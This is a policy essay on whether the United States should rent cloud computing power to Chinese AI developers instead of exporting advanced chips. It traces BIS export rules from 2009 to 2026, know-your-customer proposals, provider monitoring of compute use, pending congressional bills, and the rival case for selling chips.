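# Renting computing power instead of exporting AI chips: the argument from revocability

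## Chips, cloud rental and what US export rules cover

Compute, short for computing power, is the work processors do to train or run an AI model. The most capable models need so much of it that governments now treat its supply as a policy tool, and since 2022 the United States has required a license to export advanced AI chips to China. A foreign company can also use such chips by renting time on machines in someone else's data center. Lennart Heim, Janet Egan and coauthors, who study compute governance, argue that renting leaves the supplying country with more control than exporting does, because a provider can monitor, set conditions on and end a customer's access. Others would restrict cloud rental as tightly as chip exports, and some would allow the chips to be sold.

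An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the kind of program behind almost all current AI. Most AI chips descend from graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 are the most relevant here. A neural network consists largely of numbers called weights, and training is the long process of adjusting them using a huge body of data. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) count data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI and argue that compute is the easiest of them to govern. A government can restrict who gets chips because they are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are files that can be copied freely.

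A rough calculation gives the scale. US regulators have used 10^26 arithmetic operations as the mark of a very large training run. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a real training run gets perhaps 40 percent of that. One chip would need around 8,000 years. To finish in three months, a developer needs some 32,000 of them. (The US government rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies the trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 comes out at roughly 990 × 16, or 15,800.)

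Those chips have to work as a single system, called a cluster. Each chip holds part of the model or the data, computes its part of the next update to the weights, and exchanges results with the others before the next step can begin. Slow links leave expensive chips idle, so developers usually put a cluster in one large data center.

Smaller numbers of chips are still useful. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, discusses INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200's generation) through a data center in Indonesia. Tan judges that number enough to fine-tune (adapt) an existing frontier model, but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. The second claim slightly overstates the gap. A B200 does somewhat more than twice the work of an H100, so 2,300 of them would perform 10^26 operations in about a year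 and a half. Finishing in three months would take roughly six times as many chips, and the gap would reach orders of magnitude only for training runs much larger than 10^26 operations.

Renting computing power works much like ordinary web hosting. The customer signs a contract with a compute provider, logs in over the internet, and uploads data and code. The cluster runs the code, and the customer downloads the output, which after a training run is the set of model weights. This is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). It gives the customer far more freedom than a chatbot subscription, since the customer decides what the machines compute. Rented access is enough for training frontier models, intelligence analysis and most commercial work. Some uses still require a chip on site, and Tan gives autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions as examples.

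### Who holds the chips, and whose law applies

People speak of "the cloud" as one thing, but the legal position depends on who owns the chips and where they are.

The first case is a US provider that holds its chips in a data center in the United States. Every US authority can reach it, including courts, regulators and the agencies that use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from US cloud companies. But export law applies least here, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, regulates goods and technology that leave the country, and these chips never leave. Tan points out that a sale to a company operating inside the United States is not an export even if the buyer is the subsidiary of a foreign parent. Tan thinks Chinese firms probably do rent in the United States, though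 the evidence is thin and they have good reason to prefer places where Washington is less able to watch them.

When the same US provider builds a data center in, say, Malaysia, the chips must be exported, and BIS can require a license for the shipment and attach conditions to it. An American company still controls the machines, and US rules on the conduct of "US persons" bind it and its American staff wherever they work. But the building, the power supply and usually a local subsidiary are subject to Malaysian law, so both governments can give the operator orders.

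The third arrangement is a foreign provider's data center in a third country, outside both the United States and the restricted user's own country. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia were an example. The provider answers first to its own government, and US law applies to it mainly through the chips. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, cover all items in the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and certain foreign-made items that contain enough US content or were made with US technology. So a chip in Jakarta can remain subject to US rules years after its sale. BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending it controlled items without a license. But BIS cannot easily inspect the data center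 or order a technician there to revoke a password.

Tan notes that BIS has long had the power to restrict rental in data centers abroad by attaching conditions to the original chip exports, but historically did not use it. BIS has had few tools to restrict rental in data centers inside the United States. A customer can therefore face the least export regulation where the US government has the most physical control. The argument for renting has to account for this gap between what a government could do and what its rules currently allow.

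### Why rental was not an export

An export license is permission from BIS to send a particular item to a particular recipient. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and how the recipient plans to use it. The requirement also covers reexports from one foreign country to another and in-country transfers, where an item already abroad changes its user or its use. BIS publishes in advance whether it will presume approval, presume denial, or judge applications case by case. It can also attach conditions to a license. One condition, published in the Federal Register, applies to chips bound for China and requires the recipient to run rigorous know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is, to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips.

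These rules apply only when something is transferred. In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether they covered firms that let customers run programs on their computers over the internet. BIS (2009) answered in January that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." Any controlled software or non-public technical manuals that the provider sent to the customer would still count as exports.

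BIS also concluded from this that a provider had no duty to ask a customer's nationality, and that the provider was not the "exporter" of data that a customer produced on its machines and took home. BIS reasoned that the customer is the principal party to that transfer because it gets the main benefit, but that a customer outside the United States cannot be an "exporter" under the rules either. In AI, that data may be the valuable weights of a trained model, which such a customer could take out of the country with nobody in the exporter's role.

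The company had also asked about an existing rule that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using certain exported computers, even remotely. US export law therefore already controlled remote use in one narrow case. BIS held that the rule did not apply to cloud services where a customer's work may run on several systems at once and nobody can tell which. That makes sense for a shared pool of servers, but it fits much less well with how AI developers now rent. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years, and a provider almost certainly knows which machines it has set aside for them.

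The 2009 opinion left two narrow exceptions. A US person still needed a license to provide computing that it knew would directly assist certain missile programs, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Treasury Department sanctions, a separate body of law, could also forbid services to particular countries or persons. The weapons exception depends on what the provider knows, and the company that asked for the opinion had told BIS that a cloud provider does not see the program its customer is running.

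BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) reaffirmed the position and applied it to software that a foreign customer uses on a US server without downloading it. The customer sends data and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country. Latham & Watkins credit this opinion with letting the online software industry grow without having to treat each customer's visit as a possible export. They also caution that BIS wrote these letters about specific facts and did not mean them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. Still, the letters served as close to a complete set of rules for more than a decade.

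### From the 2022 chip controls to the 2026 rescission

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) required a license to send advanced computing chips, and computers containing them, to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. BIS said China was using such machines to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and surveil its citizens. These reasons all concern what someone computes, but the rule controlled where the hardware goes.

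A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the performance thresholds and extended the license requirement to more countries. BIS would presume approval for most buyers in the added countries, but a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China now needed a license for these chips wherever in the world it operated. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 in which BIS confirmed that this requirement, in effect since November 2023, had never lapsed. ("D:5" is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.) Under these rules, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a license to buy a single controlled chip but could rent thousands of the same chips nearby without one.

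In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a much more ambitious measure, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers, and added the first US export controls on model weights, for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. The weight controls directly affected rental, because a provider risked liability for aiding a violation if a foreign customer trained a controlled model on rented US machines and took the weights home without a license. In 2009 BIS had seen no need for providers to ask even a customer's nationality, but now they were to ask such customers whether they meant to export the model, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global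 AI Diffusion* (2025) explains.

Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, because the Trump administration told its enforcement officials not to enforce it on May 13, 2025, two days before most of the duties were to begin. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by placing them in the second tier, and promised a replacement.

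The same day, BIS qualified its earlier opinions on the cloud in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It warned that supplying chips to a foreign provider, or helping to train a model for a Chinese company, may require a license if the party involved knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had broken no rule. Ordinary commercial rental stayed lawful. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS explicit authority over such rental.

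BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule when it took effect on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after the announcement. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed the control on model weights and several license exceptions, but kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of its claim over foreign-made chips that depend on US technology. The rule also requires a license to supply chips to overseas data centers that will rent large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) interprets this as narrowing the 2009 position considerably without entirely overturning it.

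Most of this history is about what governments forbid, but they also decide what to allow, and Washington has lately been allowing more. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Once a government has decided to let a foreign user have some compute, it still has to choose between supplying the chips and renting out their use, which is the question Heim, Egan and their coauthors raise. One can believe that rented compute is easier to control than owned chips and still oppose supplying any compute to China, or want a license for every large rental.

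## The case for renting: what a provider can see, limit and switch off

When BIS tightened its chip controls in October 2023, it also asked for comments on how to handle rental. Heim and Egan (2023) responded that December with *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, which compared exporting chips with renting out access to them. Heim was then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Egan was studying at Harvard while on leave from the Australian prime minister's department.

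Heim and Egan's main point is that a government licensing a chip for export decides once, before the chip leaves, while a provider renting out computing power can reduce or stop the supply at any time. They break this difference down into four kinds of control.

| Control over | Exported chips | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|
| Country | First destination only; no direct control over resale | Provider can refuse customers by location or jurisdiction, if it checks who they are |
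| End user | First buyer only | Provider can keep verifying identities and drop customers who fail |
| End use | None after the sale | Provider sees how much compute a customer uses, which hints at the scale of the project |
| Later changes | None after export | Provider can tighten, loosen or end access at any time |

Much of the right-hand column describes things a provider could do if the rules required it. In a companion paper, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that US providers still had no duty to verify who was renting advanced chips. The table therefore sets chip controls as they stood against cloud controls that the government had yet to write. The comparison is still informative, because a government can write such rules later and apply them to existing customers, but a new rule cannot bring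 back a chip that is already in China. (Chips with built-in controls might change that, and Heim and Egan mention them as a matter for research.)

Excluding a country is also harder than the table suggests. Unlike a customs officer, who can see where a crate is going, a provider sees an account and a login. Tan notes that customers can hide behind shell companies and virtual private networks. The provider therefore has to know who its customers are before it can exclude anyone by country.

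Renting lets a government be more selective than exporting does. A few H100s would add little to what China already has, but an exporter cannot safely ignore small orders, because a buyer could combine the chips from many of them into a large cluster. A provider can rent a few dozen chips to a university and refuse to rent it ten thousand.

### One training run, on rented chips and on bought ones

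Heim and Egan give figures for a training run of 10^26 operations that takes 60 days. The developer needs at least 48,000 H100s, assuming, as before, that each reaches 40 percent of its top speed. The run uses roughly 70 million chip-hours and, at a 2023 price of $5 each, costs about $350 million.

Egan and Heim suggest that providers set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and start identity checks while a customer is still approaching it. A customer using all 48,000 chips at a steady rate would trigger the warnings on days 30 and 48 and reach the threshold on day 60, when the run would be over. If the provider waited until then to begin the checks, or to cut off a customer who had not passed them, it would be too late to stop the run.

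A provider would know about a run on 48,000 chips before it began, because in 2023, according to Heim and Egan, a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. The warnings are more useful for customers who build up their total slowly. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips, running continuously, would trigger the first warning after about nine months.

Suppose that relations between the two countries break down on day 60. A customer who bought the chips still has them and can do about 23 more runs of the same size if the chips last four years and never stop. A customer who rented can do none, as long as the provider obeys the order to cut off access and no other provider steps in. Some chips will fail, so 23 is an upper limit, and a run of fixed size also becomes less impressive as the frontier advances.

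Both customers keep the weights from the first run. Ending a rental stops future computation, but the customer keeps whatever it has already downloaded. Developers also save copies of the weights during training, so a customer that lost access on day 48 might still have a model four-fifths trained that it could finish on another cluster.

### Checks on large customers, but no ban on China

Heim and Egan recommended that BIS regulate rental through know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone whose use passed 10^26 operations, and a rule against supplying that much compute to organizations on the Entity List. For smaller customers, they mainly wanted providers to tell the Commerce Department every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region, so that officials could look for a sudden rise in Chinese demand. They also wanted other countries to adopt the same scheme, since customers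 could otherwise move to providers with laxer rules.

Egan and Heim model these checks on banking. A provider would identify a customer's directors, senior managers and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it) and compare this information with government registries. It would report customers that fit a high-risk profile, for instance because the source of their money is unclear.

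Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Customers then began splitting large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could likewise split the training of a model between providers. Egan and Heim suggest that providers use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. Antitrust law may restrict even this.

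Heim and Egan advised against banning all Chinese customers, at least for now. They thought a ban would take business from US providers and push Chinese developers toward domestic chips or less regulated countries. They also thought the government had time to wait, because no existing model had shown a national security risk that justified strong restrictions, and American companies would probably build the next generation first. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required those companies to report the results of their safety tests, so Washington would learn of a dangerous capability early and could then cut off access.

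Some of these premises were temporary. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Heim and Egan wrote that the United States could extend the restrictions beyond the Entity List once the risks became significant. Anyone who thinks the risks are now significant can cite their comment in favor of tighter limits.

A few months earlier, other researchers had opposed a general ban on renting advanced chips to anyone in China. Their paper, *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), was published by two Washington think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They thought export law let BIS impose such a ban only through its power over the conduct of US persons. A foreign provider could avoid the ban by taking Americans off its China sales team, and US companies would bear most of the cost. Tan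 has since pointed to another route, the conditions BIS can attach when it licenses the chips for export.

A second post, in June 2023, examined a ban on serving China's military, security and intelligence services. Congress had given BIS the power to impose one in December 2022, but BIS had not used it. The ban could have covered any cloud service, whether it ran on ordinary or advanced chips. Heim and Egan's limit on listed organizations is much looser because it starts at 10^26 operations. A listed company could run 10,000 H100s for more than nine months before reaching it.

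CSET expected even the narrower ban to be hard to apply without KYC rules. It would still be hard with them, because China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian firms to share technology with the armed forces, and outsiders can rarely be confident that a Chinese company is purely commercial.

In its own reply to BIS's 2023 request, CSET again advised against restricting US providers that serve Chinese customers. It warned that the United States would lose sight of what Chinese developers were doing, and thought few of them were likely to want controlled chips from US providers while the performance gap between China and the rest of the world stayed small. That estimate of demand now looks too low, judging by demand elsewhere. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to train their most advanced models.

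### Providers as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out in more detail what a government could ask of a provider. The paper covers AI regulation in general, including regulation of domestic developers, and refers readers to the 2023 comment for the comparison with chip exports. But the control that rental offers depends on the abilities the paper examines.

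A provider can play four roles. As a securer, it protects its buildings, machines and network so that outsiders cannot steal a customer's model. As a record keeper, it records who rented which chips and for how long. As a verifier, it checks the customer's identity and whether the work on the machines matches what the customer declared. As an enforcer, it limits or ends access. Airlines already do something similar when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

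Providers already keep records and close accounts, and Heim and colleagues rate both as highly feasible. If the provider and the customer are both careful about security, they can probably keep out opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. A provider cannot shut down one model and leave the customer's other work running, because it would have to look at the customer's code or data to find the model.

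The legal powers to cut off a customer were less developed than the technical means. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found no explicit legal authority to require a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be misused. The government could order a cutoff only where foreign customers had a record of using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity.

A provider may also have reasons not to cooperate. A customer on the scale of the 60-day run is worth $350 million to it. Heim and colleagues worry particularly about providers that own an AI developer or have close financial ties to one, since both companies gain if the provider files false reports. The same concern applies to a Chinese cloud company that runs a data center abroad and rents the chips to its own parent. This arrangement is formally a rental, but the provider has little reason to cut off its parent's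 access.

### What billing and network data reveal

A provider bills by the chip-hour, so it knows which chips a customer had and for how long, and can calculate the most compute the customer could have used. Customers can fake much of the personal information they give, but Heim and colleagues consider billing data very difficult or impossible to alter. The total is an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model. Egan and Heim estimate that a whole project may use two to four times the compute of the training run itself, so a customer who has used 10^26 operations may have trained a model with a quarter to a half of that.

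A provider can use network and power data to tell what kind of work the chips are doing. During training, tens of thousands of chips exchange updates in a regular rhythm, stay busy around the clock and send little to the outside world. During inference, when chips run a finished model for the public, they send a constant stream of small replies to many different addresses and are often less busy at night.

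Software can learn to recognize such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which programs trained on readings from more than 3,000 workloads could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. They doubt the result would hold in a commercial data center. Researchers have mostly generated their own test data on a few kinds of hardware, and an error rate of 5 percent may be too high if every false alarm goes to a regulator. A customer could also disguise its work, though this would probably slow it down.

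None of this shows what a model is for. A provider could recognize a large training run without knowing whether the customer meant the model to plan air strikes or recommend videos. Heim and Egan list the volume of compute in their table as a form of control over end use, but volume is a poor guide to the military and surveillance uses that BIS wanted its chip controls to prevent. They concede that some specialized models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons without needing massive amounts of compute.

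Some providers use confidential computing, in which a protected area of the processor hides the customer's code and data even from the owner of the machine. The H100 has this feature. The provider can still count chip-hours and turn the machine off. Heim and colleagues hope regulators will eventually be able to learn more through the same technology, because the protected hardware could certify a single fact about the work, such as whether the developer ran a required safety test, and keep the rest secret. When they wrote, nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

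Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, sees significant problems under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the First, which protects speech, when a government demands access to encrypted user data or makes providers build a way to decrypt it. Lu compares this to earlier disputes over encryption backdoors. Heim and Egan had offered a reply two years earlier, arguing that the usage totals providers already collect for billing are enough. Those totals are enough to find customers who are training very large models, but not to control what a customer computes, because the provider would then have to inspect the data that Lu wants to protect.

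Privacy also conflicts with one claimed benefit of rental. Tan suggests that Chinese customers could be a source of intelligence for US agencies. Heim and colleagues treat the agencies' power to demand data from US cloud companies as a reason for foreign customers to distrust those companies. They propose confidential computing to restore trust, but the more effective it was, the less the agencies would learn.

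### Renting to China instead of selling

In 2023 Heim and Egan argued for letting most Chinese customers keep supervised access to cloud computing. RAND's commentary *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) goes further and proposes rental as the way to supply China. Heim and Egan probably wrote it too. Its argument is very close to theirs, and CNAS's *Sharper* (2025) lists it with two other commentaries under the names of five analysts, including both of them.

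RAND was responding to President Trump's announcement, in August 2025, that Nvidia would pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from Chinese sales of the H20, an AI chip made for that market. Supporters said the sales would bring in money and keep China dependent on American technology. RAND argues that renting would do both and leave the United States in control. It would also create two revenue streams, because Nvidia would sell the chips to an American cloud company, which would then collect rent from Chinese customers. The rent would benefit the country more than Nvidia, which sells each chip once either way.

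Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* supports the same policy with an analogy. A chip is like a generator, whose manufacturer has no say over what the owner powers with it. A cloud provider is like a utility company, which keeps control of both the supply and the price.

RAND also argues that rental gives the United States leverage each time a contract comes up for renewal, whereas buyers replace chips only every three to four years. This advantage depends on the length of the contract. The Chinese reservations that Tan describes in Southeast Asia run for five to seven years, so a chip seller could renegotiate sooner than a provider renting on those terms. To bargain more often, the United States would have to insist on short contracts or on a right to end them early.

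Tan believes Washington can use its power to revoke access only once against China as a whole, because a general cutoff would give Beijing more reason to build up its own chip industry. That power might therefore be most useful against individual customers, or as a threat of a general cutoff that Washington never carries out.

The case for renting computing power is strongest when the alternative is selling China the chips. It is weaker when the alternative is supplying nothing, because renting then gives Chinese developers compute they would not otherwise have.

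## Two rival views: restrict the cloud too, or sell the chips

Many members of Congress would rather supply China with no advanced computing power at all. Their reasoning, as Tan sums it up, is that it is "logically inconsistent" to ban the sale of a chip but let the same customer use it over the internet. Representative Josh Gottheimer, quoted in IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), said that adversaries must not "dodge our export controls by simply renting what they can't buy." John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November 2026 rule on remote access in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that the most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy."

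BIS's original reasons for controlling chips also support restricting cloud access, because a rented chip in Malaysia is as good as an owned one in Shanghai for most weapons design, military planning and surveillance work.

*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports that China could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would raise its total computing power by about 60 percent. Those figures imply that China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents without the rentals, and that rented chips would make up more than a third of the new total.

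Washington has used chip licenses to bargain in trade talks, partly to secure Chinese rare earth minerals. Tan also argues that a license to buy chips is worth less to Beijing when Chinese companies can rent better ones. Supporters of cloud controls also say that open cloud access helps Chinese developers catch up with the American companies that paid to develop the technology.

### The bills in Congress

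The Remote Access Security Act is the main attempt to write this view into law. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. According to Wise, an export-control lawyer at Crowell & Moring, it would let BIS require licenses for remote access to controlled items and punish violations, as it already does for exports. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the government would first have to find that someone's use of the item might seriously endanger US security or foreign policy. The act itself would not forbid any rental. It would cover data centers both in the United States and abroad. Tan thinks it should cover both, because Chinese customers shut out of data centers in one place would turn to those in the other.

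The Senate has its own version, S. 3519, sponsored by two Republicans, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. Both bills were with the Senate Banking Committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's and Congress.wiki's pages, each titled *Remote Access Security Act*. In December, Senator Jim Banks urged the Senate to pass chip controls as part of the annual defense bill. According to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), he said the package included legislation from McCormick and Cotton, which may be S. 3519 or another bill.

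S. 3519 applies only to customers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and only to infrastructure as a service. IAPS objects that a customer could avoid the bill by buying platform as a service, where the provider manages the training software and the customer supplies the data. Many providers sell both, and a developer could train the same model on the same chips either way. IAPS wants the Senate to add platforms to the bill.

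The House text seems to go further by including software as a service, meaning finished programs that people use online. That would cover chatbots and give BIS clear authority over who may use American AI models. The Commerce Department has already tried to control such access without the act. In June 2026 it told Anthropic by letter that the company needed a license to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals. IAPS says it is unclear whether the letter covered people who only used the models online, but Anthropic shut off access anyway.

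Gottheimer and Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on June 26, 2026, but accounts of it differ. IANS says the bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) says it would require know-your-customer checks, and quotes Moolenaar as saying that providers will have to verify their users' identity. The difference matters because a provider that doesn't have to check its customers may have little to report.

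People who favor renting could support much of this. Heim and Egan asked for know-your-customer checks in 2023, and most of the controls in their four-row comparison require a law or rule. The charge of inconsistency weakens the case for leaving rental unregulated, but it does less damage to the claim that rental is easier to control, because the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the means to control it. The main disagreement is over whether BIS should use that power to refuse nearly every Chinese customer or to admit most of them and monitor them.

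One reason to let Chinese developers rent computing power is that US agencies could gather intelligence from their use of it. But these developers seem to prefer data centers in third countries, where US agencies see less and so would learn less. Tan leaves open whether the intelligence benefit outweighs the security risks.

### Whether the lever works only once

The other reason is leverage. Tan says that Washington can use a general cutoff only once, and that using it too early would give up future leverage for "marginal near-term gains."

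The US government had already imposed two similar restrictions in 2025, then reversed or suspended them. In April it stopped sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits, and a few months later it agreed to let them resume. It also extended export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China responded with sweeping restrictions on rare earths, and the two governments then suspended both of these measures for a year. Chinese companies returned as customers after the H20 halt, and by April 2026 they had reportedly ordered more than two million of the more powerful H200 chips.

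The United States can cut off China's access to American chips again, but this seems to become less effective with use, because Beijing was much less willing than its companies to go back to American chips. The dispute over subsidiaries suggests that the risk of retaliation is another limit. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, and American weapons makers need them.

Holding off on restricting rentals does not fully preserve the leverage they provide either. In August 2025, on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Heim said that China's big cloud companies were all buying Huawei chips as a hedge, since "they don't know when they're going to get cut off." Waiting also means forgoing the gains from restricting rentals now, which would be more than marginal if rentals really add 60 percent to China's computing power.

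### The case for selling

Nvidia has long argued that American companies should sell China the chips. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country," as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has summarized the administration's view as "Winning the AI race = market share."

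Much of this reasoning is about software. Most developers write programs for Nvidia chips using CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to Huawei's equivalent is slow and expensive. A Chinese company that keeps buying Nvidia chips keeps its engineers on CUDA and leaves Huawei with less revenue and fewer users to find faults in its software. The administration added that it was only selling old technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip.

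President Trump said he negotiated the H20 deal of August 2025 with Huang, asking for 20 percent of the revenue and settling for 15. Trump called the chip obsolete. Heim disagreed, because the H20 has about a seventh of the H100's processing power but faster memory. That makes it poor for training but very good for running finished models, especially newer ones that generate long chains of reasoning before they answer.

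On December 8, 2025, the administration approved sales of the H200 to China, this time for a 25 percent cut. The H200 has over six times the H20's processing power and is also good for training. The government collected the money by routing the chips through the United States and charging a tariff when they arrived, possibly because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Rules issued in January 2026 required a laboratory to test the chips and capped sales to China at half of Nvidia's sales to American customers.

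Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues for selling China highly capable chips, though not the best ones, for reasons other than revenue. A shortage of American chips gives Huawei a guaranteed market and China a reason to invest in the company. Huawei also sells huge numbers of phones and other devices in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. If its data center chips became nearly as good as Nvidia's, customers there might prefer to buy everything from Huawei.

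This argument assumes that Huawei lacks customers, but McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't make enough chips. Export controls on chipmaking equipment have kept China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, on an older production process, and Huawei's own plans include no chip better than the H200 before the end of 2027. Even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and four million in 2027, far above most estimates, the computing power it produces would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent. If McGuire is right, selling Nvidia chips to China would take few sales from Huawei, because Chinese companies would buy everything Huawei could make and still want more.

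McGuire's numbers also weaken the case for holding cloud restrictions in reserve. If a lack of chipmaking equipment is holding China back, it would still need years to become self-sufficient after a cloud cutoff, however much Beijing spent in response. Supporters of renting cannot easily use these figures against chip sales and also warn that restricting the cloud would quickly create a Chinese rival.

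A further weakness of the software argument is that Chinese developers have used CUDA to build competitors to American models. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) points out that they trained 100 of their 103 models from the previous year on American hardware. Heim likewise says that "there are no values, no constraints that come with selling chips." He treats switching away from CUDA as a one-time cost, which Google and others have paid when they moved to different chips.

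Trump had discussed the H20 like a property deal, and Heim replied that owners often rent out real estate instead of selling it. RAND's commentary also argues for renting, because renting too brings in revenue and keeps China on American technology. Anyone who wants to sell chips for those reasons has to explain why renting would not be enough. One possible answer is that Chinese customers, or their government, would not accept renting.

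### Limiting the total

Phillips-Robins and Tan seek a middle course in AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026). They take the administration's wish to sell as given, and argue that it should focus less on which generation of chip it sells and more on the total. The United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. They would sell only chips no better than the best China mass-produces, and would limit sales to keep the ratio around 8 or 9 to 1. Moolenaar has proposed a stricter version that would stop sales whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1.

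A rough calculation shows how far this is from the January rules. Suppose China has the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that the IAPS figures imply, and the United States has ten times as many. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100. If the American total stayed fixed, a ratio of 9 to 1 would allow about 120,000 H200s, and 8 to 1 about 280,000. The January cap could allow two million, which would bring the ratio below 4 to 1. The American total is actually growing fast, so the 9 to 1 and 8 to 1 ratios would allow more chips than these estimates.

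The proposal counts the chips each country has but leaves out rented computing power. If China also rents 670,000 H100-equivalents abroad, the ratio of computing power that each side can use is already nearer 6 to 1. A limit on sales alone would also give Chinese companies another reason to rent. Even the totals for owned chips are uncertain. Phillips-Robins and Tan cite one estimate of 200,000 chips for Huawei's 2025 production and another of 800,000.

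### Customers who expect to lose access

Renting appeals to the supplier mainly because access can be revoked, but that is a drawback for the customer. A company that could lose its computing power overnight has a reason to look for a supplier that Washington cannot control, and for a Chinese company that means Huawei.

Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, find this worry throughout Chinese commentary on the H200. The H20 halt of April 2025 came without warning for companies that had built their systems around the chip. In December 2025 the state newspaper *Economic Daily* argued that a temporary loosening could not restore trust, because companies would still fear the next interruption. Other commentators warned against CUDA because it makes leaving Nvidia harder, which is also why Washington likes it.

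Chinese officials have also worried about chips already in the country. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, and state media said foreign chips might be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied any wrongdoing. At the time, US lawmakers were discussing a bill that would require exported chips to report their location. Controls built into chips would give an exporter some of the power a cloud provider has, and they seem to cause the same distrust.

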